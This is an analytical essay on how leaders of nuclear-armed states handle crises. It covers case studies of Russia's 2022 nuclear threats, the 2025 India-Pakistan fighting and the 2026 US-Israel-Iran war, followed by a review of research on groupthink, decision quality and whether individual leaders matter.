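|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Donald Trump, president | January 2025 | 2017–21 |
| Russia | Vladimir Putin, president | May 2012 | President or prime minister since 1999 |
| United Kingdom | Andy Burnham, prime minister | July 2026 | None |
| France | Emmanuel Macron, president | May 2017 | None |
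| China | Xi Jinping, Communist Party leader and president | November 2012 | None |
| India | Narendra Modi, prime minister | May 2014 | None |
| Pakistan | Shehbaz Sharif, prime minister | March 2024 | 2022–23 |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, supreme leader | December 2011 | None |
| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu, caretaker prime minister | December 2022 | 1996–99, 2009–21 |

The last row may soon be out of date. AP's *Eisenkot has until midnight to form a new Israeli government, unseat Netanyahu* (2026) reports that at midday on 6 December, the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot was still short of the 61 seats he needed to replace Netanyahu. He had until midnight, or two more weeks if he asked for them. In Pakistan, the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, probably matters at least as much in a crisis as the prime minister does.

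Some of these leaders have played more than one part in recent crises. Trump exchanged nuclear threats with Kim in 2017, then met him three times without ending North Korea's nuclear programme. In May 2025 Trump's government helped stop a war between India and Pakistan, and nine months later he started one with Iran. Sharif led Pakistan in the first war and mediated in the second. Researchers can therefore compare the same person's decisions in different positions, which older cases rarely allow.

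### Russia's threats over Ukraine, autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops routed Russian forces near Kharkiv and were advancing towards Kherson, where tens of thousands of Russian soldiers had a wide river behind them. On 21 September Putin called up 300,000 reservists and said that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory. "This is not a bluff," he added. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land that Ukrainian troops held, so his threat, taken literally, now covered towns that Ukraine was about to recapture. He also said that day that the United States had set a precedent by using nuclear weapons on Japan.

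Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said on 25 September that the United States had responded by privately warning the Kremlin of "catastrophic consequences" if it used a nuclear weapon. He did not say publicly what they would be. On 6 October Biden told a group of donors that the world had not faced such a prospect of "Armageddon" since 1962, and that he was trying to work out how Putin could find a way out. His press secretary said the next day that the government had seen no sign of Russian preparations to use nuclear weapons. Biden was right to consider how Putin could get out, but he described the danger in more alarming terms than his staff thought the evidence required.

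The first test of Putin's threat came soon afterwards, on 8 October, when an explosion damaged the bridge to Crimea. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and regarded it as its own territory. It responded with missile attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons.

On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to say that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. The three Western governments rejected the claim and feared it was a pretext for escalation. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, to visit the sites Russia had named, and on 3 November the agency reported no sign of any such work. Inviting the inspectors was a skilful move because it removed that possible pretext in less than two weeks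 without making a threat.

By then Putin had begun to step back. On 27 October he said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. On 9 November Shoigu ordered a retreat from the city of Kherson after a general recommended it on television. Putin did not appear. Five days later William Burns, the director of the CIA, met Russia's foreign intelligence chief in Ankara to repeat the American warning.

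American accounts leave it unclear how close Putin came to using a nuclear weapon. Bob Woodward's book *War* reports that the White House at one point put the chance at 50%. David Sanger of the New York Times gave a similar figure for a scenario in which Russian lines collapsed and Ukraine threatened Crimea. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later spoke of the probability going from perhaps 5% to 15%. These figures can be reconciled. If a collapse had a 20% chance and would have led to nuclear use half the time, the overall risk was 10%. In that case, a president who heard "50%" and missed the condition would have overestimated the risk fivefold.

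Participants disagree about why Putin did not use nuclear weapons. American officials have credited their own warnings, as well as messages from Xi and Modi. Xi publicly opposed nuclear threats on 4 November, a week after Putin had already played down the idea of using nuclear weapons, so if China restrained him, it must have done so earlier and in private. Russian officials say they never threatened anyone and were only restating their doctrine. Other observers think Putin was bluffing and got much of what he wanted, since fear of escalation made the United States slower to send Ukraine long-range missiles.

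The retreat from Kherson counts in Putin's favour. He gave up a regional capital that he had declared Russian for ever only six weeks before, and he had generals present the decision on camera. But he had made the retreat more humiliating by annexing the city when his army was already struggling to hold it. He had also started the war assuming it would be short. If he was bluffing, his denial will make his next threat harder to believe, and he may have to take greater risks to prove he means it.

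### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan lasted four days.

| Date in 2025 | Main events |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement and offers to join a neutral inquiry. |
| 23–24 April | India suspends a 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers. Pakistan says that diverting its water would be an act of war. |
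| 7 May | India strikes nine sites that it calls terrorist camps. Pakistan shoots down Indian aircraft. |
| 8–9 May | Both sides send drones across the border, and their artillery exchanges fire in Kashmir. |
| 10 May, morning | India attacks Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacks Indian ones. |
| 10 May, afternoon | The two armies' heads of operations agree by telephone to stop at 5 pm Indian time. |

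India began with limited aims. It first described its strikes as "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said that they had avoided Pakistani military facilities. An Indian naval attaché told a seminar in June that the air force had lost aircraft because political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences, though India's embassy said that reports had taken the remark out of context. After losing the aircraft, India widened its targets, and within three days it was bombing air bases across Pakistan.

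One of them was Nur Khan, near the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India may have chosen it only because it was an important air base, but a nervous Pakistani commander could have taken the attack as the start of an attempt to disable the nuclear force. The same morning, Pakistan's military said that Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the weapons. A few hours later, the defence minister said that no meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been a deliberate signal, aimed at Washington as much as at Delhi, which Pakistan withdrew once it had worked. It may instead have been the result of two parts of the government failing to talk to each other, and an opponent could not have told which explanation was right.

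American policy changed quickly too. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance said on television that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, according to CNN, he called Modi after receiving alarming intelligence, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to leaders on both sides, including Munir. Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either government did. The ceasefire held after a few hours of violations.

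The three governments have given different accounts of how the crisis ended, and each has a reason for its version. Trump said he had prevented a nuclear war by threatening to cut off trade. Pakistan, which has long wanted outsiders involved in Kashmir, thanked him and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India has long opposed outside involvement, and said that Pakistan's army had asked for the ceasefire directly and that trade never came up. The phone call between the two officers certainly happened, but American pressure may well have persuaded Pakistan to make it, in which case the American and Indian accounts are both partly true.

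The claim about nuclear war is weaker. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, said three weeks later that there was a lot of room between the fighting and any use of nuclear weapons. His Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, said the two countries had not moved towards using them. Both men had reasons to be reassuring, but their agreement is still some evidence, because they rarely agree and their forces had just fought each other. Mirza also warned that the next crisis could be worse, because the fighting had spread beyond Kashmir and outsiders might have too little time to step in.

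The leaders' later statements may have made that more likely. On 12 May Modi said India had only paused its operation, would answer any future terrorist attack on its own terms and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Kennedy made a similar promise about Cuba in 1962 and then found it hard to do nothing. Modi's promise is riskier in one respect, because a few gunmen whom neither government controls could force him to choose between war and a loss of face. Both governments also told their people that they had won. If the leaders believe it, their shared optimism will narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept in the next crisis.

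### The United States, Israel and Iran, 2026

Iran's war with Israel and the United States is a test of how leaders bargain over who gets nuclear weapons, though it was never likely to become a nuclear exchange because Iran has none. Israel and then the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the level used in weapons. Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. In February 2026 Trump said that Iran had restarted its programme, which was hard to reconcile with his earlier claim.

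The two governments were holding indirect talks that month while American forces gathered nearby. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, gives the attackers' stated aims as regime change and an attack on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The first aim undermined any bargain over the second, because Iran's leaders would gain nothing by giving up uranium if the attackers meant to remove them anyway. Khamenei's son Mojtaba replaced him within about a week.

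The British foreign secretary told Parliament that by 17 March Iran had retaliated with over 900 missiles and over 3,000 drones across 13 countries (Hansard, 2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The closure gave Iran its best bargaining chip. Attacking so many neighbours was less wise, because several of them then joined the war against it. American leaders had little excuse for being surprised by the closure, since Iran had threatened it for decades.

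Pakistan arranged a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April. Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) notes that the announcement came shortly before a deadline set by Trump. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iran, but on 21 April it extended the ceasefire indefinitely. In June the mediators produced a memorandum of fourteen paragraphs, whose main terms appear in Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026):

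- Both sides and their allies would stop fighting everywhere, including in Lebanon.
- Iran would reopen the strait and agree on its future management with Oman.
- Iran would never make or buy nuclear weapons, and would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision.
- The United States would end its sanctions.
- The two sides would settle uranium enrichment and everything else within 60 days, or longer if both agreed.

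The memorandum involved several well-made compromises. Iran could dilute its uranium at home instead of handing it to an enemy. Trump signed at Versailles and President Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran, so they did not have to appear together. Mojtaba Khamenei said he had given his permission despite holding a "different view", which let the agreement go ahead without tying his reputation to it.

It was also vague about sanctions. The published text committed the United States to "terminate all types of sanctions", but in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) American officials described a draft that would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Perhaps waivers were to come first and permanent termination would follow a final deal. Iranians had reason to want that in writing, as Trump had abandoned an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018 and had attacked in the middle of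 negotiations in 2026. The deadline was another weak point, because the negotiators of that earlier agreement took about twenty months to get from an interim deal to a final one, and they weren't also trying to end a war.

Less than two weeks into the truce, an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait and the United States retaliated. After several days of strikes, Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026) reported an agreement to stop, and negotiators met in Doha. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after more Iranian attacks on ships. In Hansard's *Iran Conflict* (2026), a British minister blamed Iran for striking the territory or vessels of Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The 60 days ran out in August with no final deal. Six months after the first strikes, Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found that no talks were under way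 and that Iran and the United States were both running naval blockades.

### Mixed messages in the autumn

Large-scale strikes had evidently paused by the autumn, because both governments were discussing whether they would resume. Trump's statements pointed in several directions:

- In late September he said that the two countries had held talks, while AP's *Trump Says US, Tehran Held Talks Amid Threat to 'Annihilate' Iran* (2026) also reported the threat in its title.
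- On 4 November, the day after his party lost control of Congress, he said that he would "do it again".
- On 8 November he called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, as reported by Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.
- On 12 November he took Vance off the negotiations and said that the United States did not need a deal.
- On 1 December he ruled out seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

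Iran, like Moscow in 1973, had to guess what would provoke an attack or secure a deal, though a sympathetic reader could see Trump's statements as a familiar bargaining tactic, since buyers often get a better price by walking away. Trump acted more cautiously than he spoke. In the same week as his last statement, his administration discouraged Netanyahu from striking Iran again, according to PBS News' *AP report* (2026).

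Iran's leaders also made it harder for themselves to negotiate. Vance had written to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Rezaei called the letter a sign of Iran's "strength and victory", and the foreign minister saw no need to meet. An American politician whose offer is described as a surrender has good reason not to make another.

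### Who gets the blame for the war

Trump says striking Iran was necessary and, in the long term, "the only answer". His strongest argument is that Iran still has no bomb. Critics reply that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building one, and the Arms Control Association calls the attack illegal. Nobody can observe what Iran would have done if the United States had kept negotiating.

After two bombing campaigns, the Islamic Republic is still in power, and the outside world knows less about Iran's most dangerous nuclear material than it did before them. On 13 November the IAEA asked for urgent access to Isfahan, where it had seen regular traffic near the tunnels in which Iran is thought to keep enriched uranium. It also wanted design information about an enrichment plant there that inspectors had been due to visit on the day Israel attacked in June 2025. The Pentagon put military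 spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. Vance said of the midterm elections that "the reason we lost is the war."

Results are a poor guide to judgement, so the case against the decision to attack rests more on what Trump and Netanyahu could have known beforehand. They chose an aim that gave Iran's rulers no reason to yield, and Iran had publicly threatened its most damaging response for years. The case against Iran's leaders is similar. They kept inspectors away from the uranium when letting them in might have weakened the argument for attacking Iran, and they put a favourable agreement at risk in order to control a shipping lane.

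It is harder to say how far Netanyahu drove the American decisions. News reports describe him lobbying Trump for a joint attack early in 2026. Two accounts of October contradict each other. Ruberry (2026), in *FT*, relayed a Financial Times report that Netanyahu was pressing Trump to resume the strikes before both men faced elections. Israel National News' *US pressured Israel to strike Iran before elections* (2026) relayed an Israeli journalist's account that Washington was pressing Israel to strike and wanted it to carry the political risk. The two leaders' public statements suggest that neither needed much persuading. Scheer and Rose (2026), in *Netanyahu touts Trump endorsement on eve of vote*, quote Trump as saying that they should "finish the job" and report that Netanyahu hinted at restarting the war if he won.

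### What is still secret

Outsiders do not know whether Putin ever asked for nuclear options in 2022, or whether the units that handle Russian warheads received unusual orders. They have not seen the intelligence that led Vance to call Modi, and they do not know what Pakistan's nuclear commanders did on the morning of 10 May. On the Iran war, they do not know what advice Trump received before he gave the order, they have not seen the text of Vance's letter, and they know almost nothing about how Mojtaba Khamenei makes decisions. Such information can stay secret for a long time, as Kennedy's fallback plan for a public missile trade did for 25 years.

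It is too early to say whether American warnings stopped a Russian nuclear strike or whether Russia was never going to launch one. It is also too early to say whether Trump prevented a nuclear war in South Asia, as he claims. The attack on Iran may have delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely, depending on uranium that inspectors cannot find and on decisions that Iran's new leaders may not have made yet.

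Other judgements can be firmer because the acts were public. Putin annexed land that he could not hold, Modi limited his own options before the next attack, and Trump demanded the end of a government he later needed to make a deal with. But the public evidence probably makes leaders look worse than the full record would, because they boast in public and keep their concessions private. Kennedy, for example, kept secret his agreement to trade away the American missiles in Turkey.

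## Comparing decision procedures across many crises

Careful decisions should turn out better on average, though a careless one can turn out well through luck. Since the 1980s, political scientists have tested this by scoring how governments made decisions in many crises and how those crises turned out, then checking whether the two scores correlate.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis began this line of research in the early 1970s with his theory of groupthink. He proposed that able advisers in a close-knit group can make terrible decisions because they want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis developed the theory from four American failures: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation in Vietnam.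 He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

In Janis's theory of groupthink, a close-knit group is most at risk when it is cut off from outsiders, when its leader pushes a preferred option and when it has no habit of working methodically. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and mistake silence for agreement. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, list seven defects that are supposed to follow, such as considering too few options and making no contingency plans.

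Janis knew how each case had ended before he looked for groupthink in it, and later tests have cast doubt on the theory. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes an experiment that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two and significantly contradicted seven. Philip Tetlock and colleagues re-examined ten historical cases in 1992 and agreed with Janis about which of his groups had decided badly. But they attributed the bad decisions to faulty organisation and procedures, and found little sign that closeness among group members was the cause.

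Janis may therefore have been wrong about why groups follow bad procedures but right that bad procedures lead to bad results.

### Nineteen crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested that second claim on 19 crises that American presidents handled between 1947 and 1973. They counted how many of the seven defects each decision showed. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse results on both measures.

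Both correlations were about 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. That is a strong relationship, but with only 19 cases, the true figure for each could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

The correlation may even be suspiciously strong. In the earlier example, a careful leader has a 1% risk of war in each crisis and a reckless one has a risk of one in three. If each kind of leader handled half of all crises, the correlation between carefulness and peace would be only about 0.43, because reckless leaders would usually avoid war too. Experts can distinguish more outcomes than war and peace, so a higher figure is possible. But when luck matters this much, a correlation of 0.6 is a reason to ask whether knowing how each crisis ended influenced the scorers.

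### Scoring the invasion of Iraq

The American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates how scoring works. The evidence in the table comes from *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017), which compares the two American wars against Iraq. The marks are one reasonable reading of that evidence.

| Defect | Evidence from 2003 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few alternatives | Officials weighed invading with a small force against not invading, and left out a large occupation force | Yes |
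| Objectives not thought through | President George W. Bush came to want a democratic Iraq without committing what it would take | Yes |
| No second look at the preferred choice | A general told Bush that "lord mayors" would run Iraqi cities after the war, and Bush asked little more | Yes |
| No second look at rejected choices | Colin Powell, the sceptical secretary of state, lost influence but did persuade Bush to involve the United Nations | Arguable |
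| Poor search for information | Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, controlled the postwar planning, and nobody tested its optimistic assumptions | Yes |
| Biased use of information | Officials relied on the apparent success of a small force in Afghanistan and ignored evidence about costs | Yes |
| No contingency plans | Officials planned for a humanitarian emergency but did not guard against other postwar dangers | Arguable |

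The decision has between five and seven of the seven defects. The planning for the 1991 war would have far fewer. In October 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, and Powell, then the country's most senior officer, questioned the plan for attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait and thought parts of it unwise. President George H. W. Bush, the younger Bush's father, questioned it the next day and concluded that his forces were not ready. Before the fighting began, he was also worrying about how to end it.

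Saunders finds more of the closeness Janis warned about in 1991 than in 2003, when George W. Bush's advisers were bitter rivals. The 1991 group made the better decision, which doesn't fit Janis's warning. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, Mintz and Wayne describe the opposite problem, "polythink", in which a group is too divided to decide well.

Hindsight affects some of these marks more than others. Documents from before the war can show whether officials studied a large occupation force. But a scorer has to judge whether a search for information was "poor", and one who knows that the occupation went badly will probably apply a high standard. Many of the journalists and scholars whom Saunders cites were trying to explain a failure. If Iraq had been peaceful by 2004, some of them might have praised Bush for setting a goal and trusting experienced people to reach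 it.

Ratings of outcomes also depend on when the experts give them. Many people thought it prudent to leave Saddam Hussein in power in 1991. Others later called it a failure to finish the job, especially after the uprisings in Iraq ended in a humanitarian crisis.

### The dispute over 1962

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, and argued that Herek, Janis and Huth had relied on incomplete sources. He thought the new evidence cast doubt on both their conclusions and the seven defects as a test of good decision-making. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

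Transcripts of Kennedy's meetings were only starting to come out when the original study appeared. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, people had regarded the crisis as Kennedy's finest hour for about 25 years. A reputation like that can lead historians to describe the meetings as thoughtful and experts to rate the outcome as excellent, so the two scores agree partly because both reflect the reputation.

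With only 19 crises, one mistaken score could decide whether the study found a statistically significant correlation. Suppose the missile crisis scored 1.5 standard deviations above average for both process and outcome, and new evidence moved its process score to 1.5 standard deviations below average. The correlation across all the crises would fall from 0.6 to about 0.35, below the roughly 0.46 needed to pass the usual significance test.

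It is also unclear what should count as one decision. In a 1989 reanalysis that Esser describes, Clark McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, and McCauley classed this as groupthink. The group then spent days choosing the form of that response, and McCauley agreed with Janis that this part went well. A scorer could therefore give the same group a good or bad mark depending on which decision they scored.

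### More cases and more variables

Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow, who have done the most to extend this research, went back to the same 19 crises in *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) to ask what came before the errors. Errors were more common when leaders did not usually stay impartial, when groups had no methodical procedures, and when members overrated their own group, closed their minds or pressed one another to agree. Similar backgrounds and a recent failure, which Janis had also expected to matter, made no clear difference.

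*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) scored 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and used outcome ratings from 21 foreign-policy experts. How the group was organised and how it handled information both predicted how well the decision served national interests and whether it increased conflict. The earlier study's sample ended in 1973, so the two studies have no cases in common. The later study is therefore close to an independent confirmation of the earlier one, though both share the problem of hindsight.

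Schafer and Crichlow (2010) increased the number of cases to 39 in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*. Fulton (2010) counts 37 variables in a review of the book: 11 for the situation, 11 for the group's structure, 8 for its procedures and 7 for the leader's psychology. That is far too many for 39 cases. If none of the 37 had a real effect, about two would still pass the usual significance test by chance, and a single equation containing all of them could fit almost any set of outcomes. The broad result, that structure and procedure matter, is therefore more believable than any finding about one variable.

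Fulton reads the book's tables as showing that distrust of other people's motives was the only trait consistently associated with worse decisions. Schafer and Crichlow conclude that politically skilled leaders who are self-confident and want power tend to get better results. This fits poorly with the idea that confidence mainly leads to blunders, although a leader can be confident of running a meeting well without being confident of winning a war.

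*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) adds information about presidents and their advisers to every American case in the International Crisis Behavior data, a large database of crises. Leaders' traits, the organisation of their advisers and the political context all affected how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response, even after controlling for factors such as the difference in power between the two sides. Hindsight distorts these measures less than it distorts expert ratings of success, which the study avoids. But violence is not the same as failure, so the study is better evidence that presidents and their procedures make a difference than that careful procedures lead to good results.

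Nearly all this evidence concerns the United States, because scorers need minutes, memoirs and candid interviews. The 2010 book examined the psychology of nine leaders, six of them American presidents. Nobody can yet score Xi Jinping's or Kim Jong Un's meetings with their advisers in the same way. Fulton also points out that the book scores only one side of each dispute, though the opponent helps determine the outcome.

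### Do hard crises explain both?

A dangerous crisis may cause sloppy meetings and also be likely to end badly however good the meetings are. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, explains how a crisis could make meetings worse. Moderate stress often improves people's performance, but severe stress makes their thinking more rigid and short-sighted. They may recover if they have time, but a sudden crisis may not give them enough.

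Suppose that half of all crises are easy, half are hard, and procedure has no effect on outcomes. Leaders follow a careful procedure in 80% of easy crises and 20% of hard ones. Whichever procedure they follow, 80% of easy crises and 20% of hard ones end well. Good outcomes would then follow 68% of careful decisions and 32% of careless ones. Anyone who ignored difficulty would conclude that careful procedure more than doubled the chance of success.

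That example gives a correlation of 0.36. To produce a correlation of 0.6 if procedure had no effect, difficulty would have to determine both the process and the outcome almost nine times in ten, which seems implausible. Difficulty could still account for a large part of the relationship.

Schafer and Crichlow's results also count against difficulty as the whole explanation. In their 2002 study, stress and time pressure had very little effect on how well groups handled information or on outcomes. Presidents also choose their senior staff and set up their committees largely before a crisis begins, so the crisis cannot have caused those choices. An opponent who refuses every reasonable deal also makes a crisis difficult, but this would spoil outcomes without necessarily making the meetings worse, so it would tend to hide the benefits of good procedure.

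None of these samples includes a nuclear war, and few of the cases came close to one, so the evidence on how careful procedure affects the most dangerous crises comes from only a handful of examples.

### The complexity of leaders' statements

Another method needs no record of private meetings. In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored governments' messages from 1 to 7 on how many sides of a problem they covered and how well they connected those sides. "They are aggressors and must be stopped" would score low. A higher-scoring message might say that the other side could be either aggressive or frightened, and that a show of force might deter an aggressive government but provoke a frightened one.

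Leaders' messages were simpler in the crises of 1914 and 1950, which ended in war, than in those of 1911, 1948 and 1962, which did not. As the crises neared their peak, the messages became simpler in 1914 and more complex in 1962. In 1979 Tetlock applied a similar method to Janis's cases and found that leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simply about the issues and more warmly about their own side but, contrary to groupthink theory, were no more hostile about their opponents.

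Five crises are too few to rule out chance. Even if the two that ended in war had the two lowest scores, that would happen by chance one time in ten. It is also unclear what causes what, since a leader who has already decided to fight has less reason to discuss the other side's point of view. Public statements are even harder to interpret than diplomatic messages, because speechwriters draft them to persuade. Simple language may therefore help predict war even if it isn't evidence that the leader thinks simply.

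### Experienced advisers and inexperienced presidents

Saunders argues that experienced advisers cannot make up for a president's inexperience in foreign policy, although inexperienced American presidents often point to their advisers to reassure voters. An inexperienced president is less able to notice gaps in a plan, and advisers who know this have less reason to look for the gaps themselves. These advisers also feel freer to make the important choices, and they gather information mainly about the options they prefer. Such a president may find it hard to keep a respected dissenter close, because disagreement with an expert would draw attention to the president's inexperience.

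The two Iraq wars come close to a controlled comparison, which the famous nuclear crises rarely allow. Both presidents were Republicans from the same family, they faced the same enemy, and several of the same people advised them. But the elder Bush had been director of the CIA, ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China and vice president, while his son had almost no foreign-policy experience. Before the 2003 war, the younger Bush asked his national security adviser whether a "humanitarian army" would follow the American one into Iraq. Cheney, who had helped find the weaknesses in the 1990 plan, was now vice president and pressed for an invasion. Powell said that Cheney had not changed, but that nobody was containing him any longer.

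The comparison is still imperfect because father and son differed in more than experience. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made doing nothing about Iraq look more dangerous, and some officials may have avoided studying the costs of the war because they wanted it. Comparing the younger Bush with himself a few years later gives better evidence. By 2007, when he sent more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his generals, listening to outside experts and overruling powerful opponents of the plan. Like Reagan, he seems to have learned on the job, but only after several years and with the war going badly.

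But experience can make leaders overconfident, and the elder Bush's knowledge may have discouraged people from contradicting him. Saunders also stresses that expertise rarely carries over from one field to another. Even chess masters lose much of their advantage when the pieces are in random positions. A president who has spent decades on alliances and arms control could therefore be as dependent on advisers about superintelligence as the younger Bush was about Iraq.

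## Who becomes a leader, and what difference it makes

The comparison of the two Bushes suggests that different presidents make different decisions, but not everyone accepts that individuals matter much. Tolstoy thought that famous leaders merely gave their names to events that nobody could have changed. If he was right, leaders' judgement hardly matters, and neither does the way countries choose them. But the military historian John Keegan thought that the life stories of just six men contained the twentieth century's political history.

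### When a leader dies in office

Voters tend to re-elect governments in a boom, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing. Because the economy affects when leaders change, comparing a country's fortunes under successive leaders does not settle how much difference the leaders made. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so a lasting change afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

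They listed 1,108 leaders who held power in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and found 57 deaths of this kind with enough economic data. For each death, they compared growth in income per person over the five years before it with growth over the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death so that brief turmoil would not distort the result. On average, growth neither rose nor fell, as one would expect if some of the dead leaders were better than their successors and others worse. But the variance of the change in growth was 31% higher than in normal times.

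From this they estimated how much a leader's quality matters:

θ² = (J − 1)σ² / (T(1 − ρ))

Here θ is the extra yearly growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average. J is the variance of the change in growth around leaders' deaths divided by its normal variance, or 1.31. σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the number of years counted on each side of a death, which is five. ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If ρ is zero, θ is √(0.31 × 36 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would be under an average leader.

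In the best-known cases, economic growth changed sharply after the leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. After many of the other deaths, growth did not visibly change.

The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats alone, and the effect was strongest where no party or legislature could resist the ruler. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders. Perhaps parliaments and other institutions kept those leaders from doing the economy much good or harm. Or perhaps the successors were so similar to the leaders they replaced (ρ close to 1) that the change made little difference, as might happen when a deputy from the same party takes over. The first explanation offers little reassurance about nuclear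 weapons, because a democracy may put far fewer checks on a launch order than on a budget.

Jones and Olken also looked for changes in foreign and civil wars after the deaths and found none. But wars are rare. If each country started one every thirty years on average, 57 countries would start only nine or ten in five years, and with so few wars the study could detect only a very large effect.

Showing that leaders differ is also much easier than identifying which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. If other factors cause annual growth to vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a five-year average has a standard error of 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. That is nearly twice the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation above average. Judgement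 in a nuclear crisis is even harder to assess, because most leaders never face one, whereas growth is measured every year.

### Assassinations that failed

Jones and Olken's later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), studied assassination attempts, in which luck often decides whether the leader lives. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off behind the speaker's platform. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader, and compared what happened after successes and failures.

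When an assassination attempt killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than when an attempt failed. The results for war were less clear. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there were weaker signs that it shortened large ones.

This method measures the effects of the attack as well as the difference between two leaders, because a murder can provoke reprisals and a failed attempt can provoke a crackdown. Still, the evidence from both kinds of death makes Tolstoy's view hard to defend, at least for rulers with few checks on their power.

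### What the contest for power rewards

Elections reward people who can raise money, hold a coalition together and persuade strangers. Some of this takes judgement. Politicians soon learn from polls whether they guessed right about voters, but they may go a whole career without similar feedback on their guesses about a foreign rival. They also bargain mostly with people they will meet again, under rules that a court or a party can enforce, whereas nobody can enforce a deal between two nuclear powers.

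Economic theory gives some reason to expect weak candidates. Able people can usually earn more outside politics, and they benefit from good government whether or not they take part in it. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction in Sweden, where official records cover the whole population. For men, the records include intelligence and leadership scores from the military's enlistment tests, which most took at about 18, before any political career. On average, politicians were significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. The advantage remained after Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for family background.

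That is good evidence that a democracy can attract able people. But most of these politicians sat on municipal councils, and the tests did not measure how well they estimated small risks or understood an enemy. Able legislators may also choose one of the less able among them as leader.

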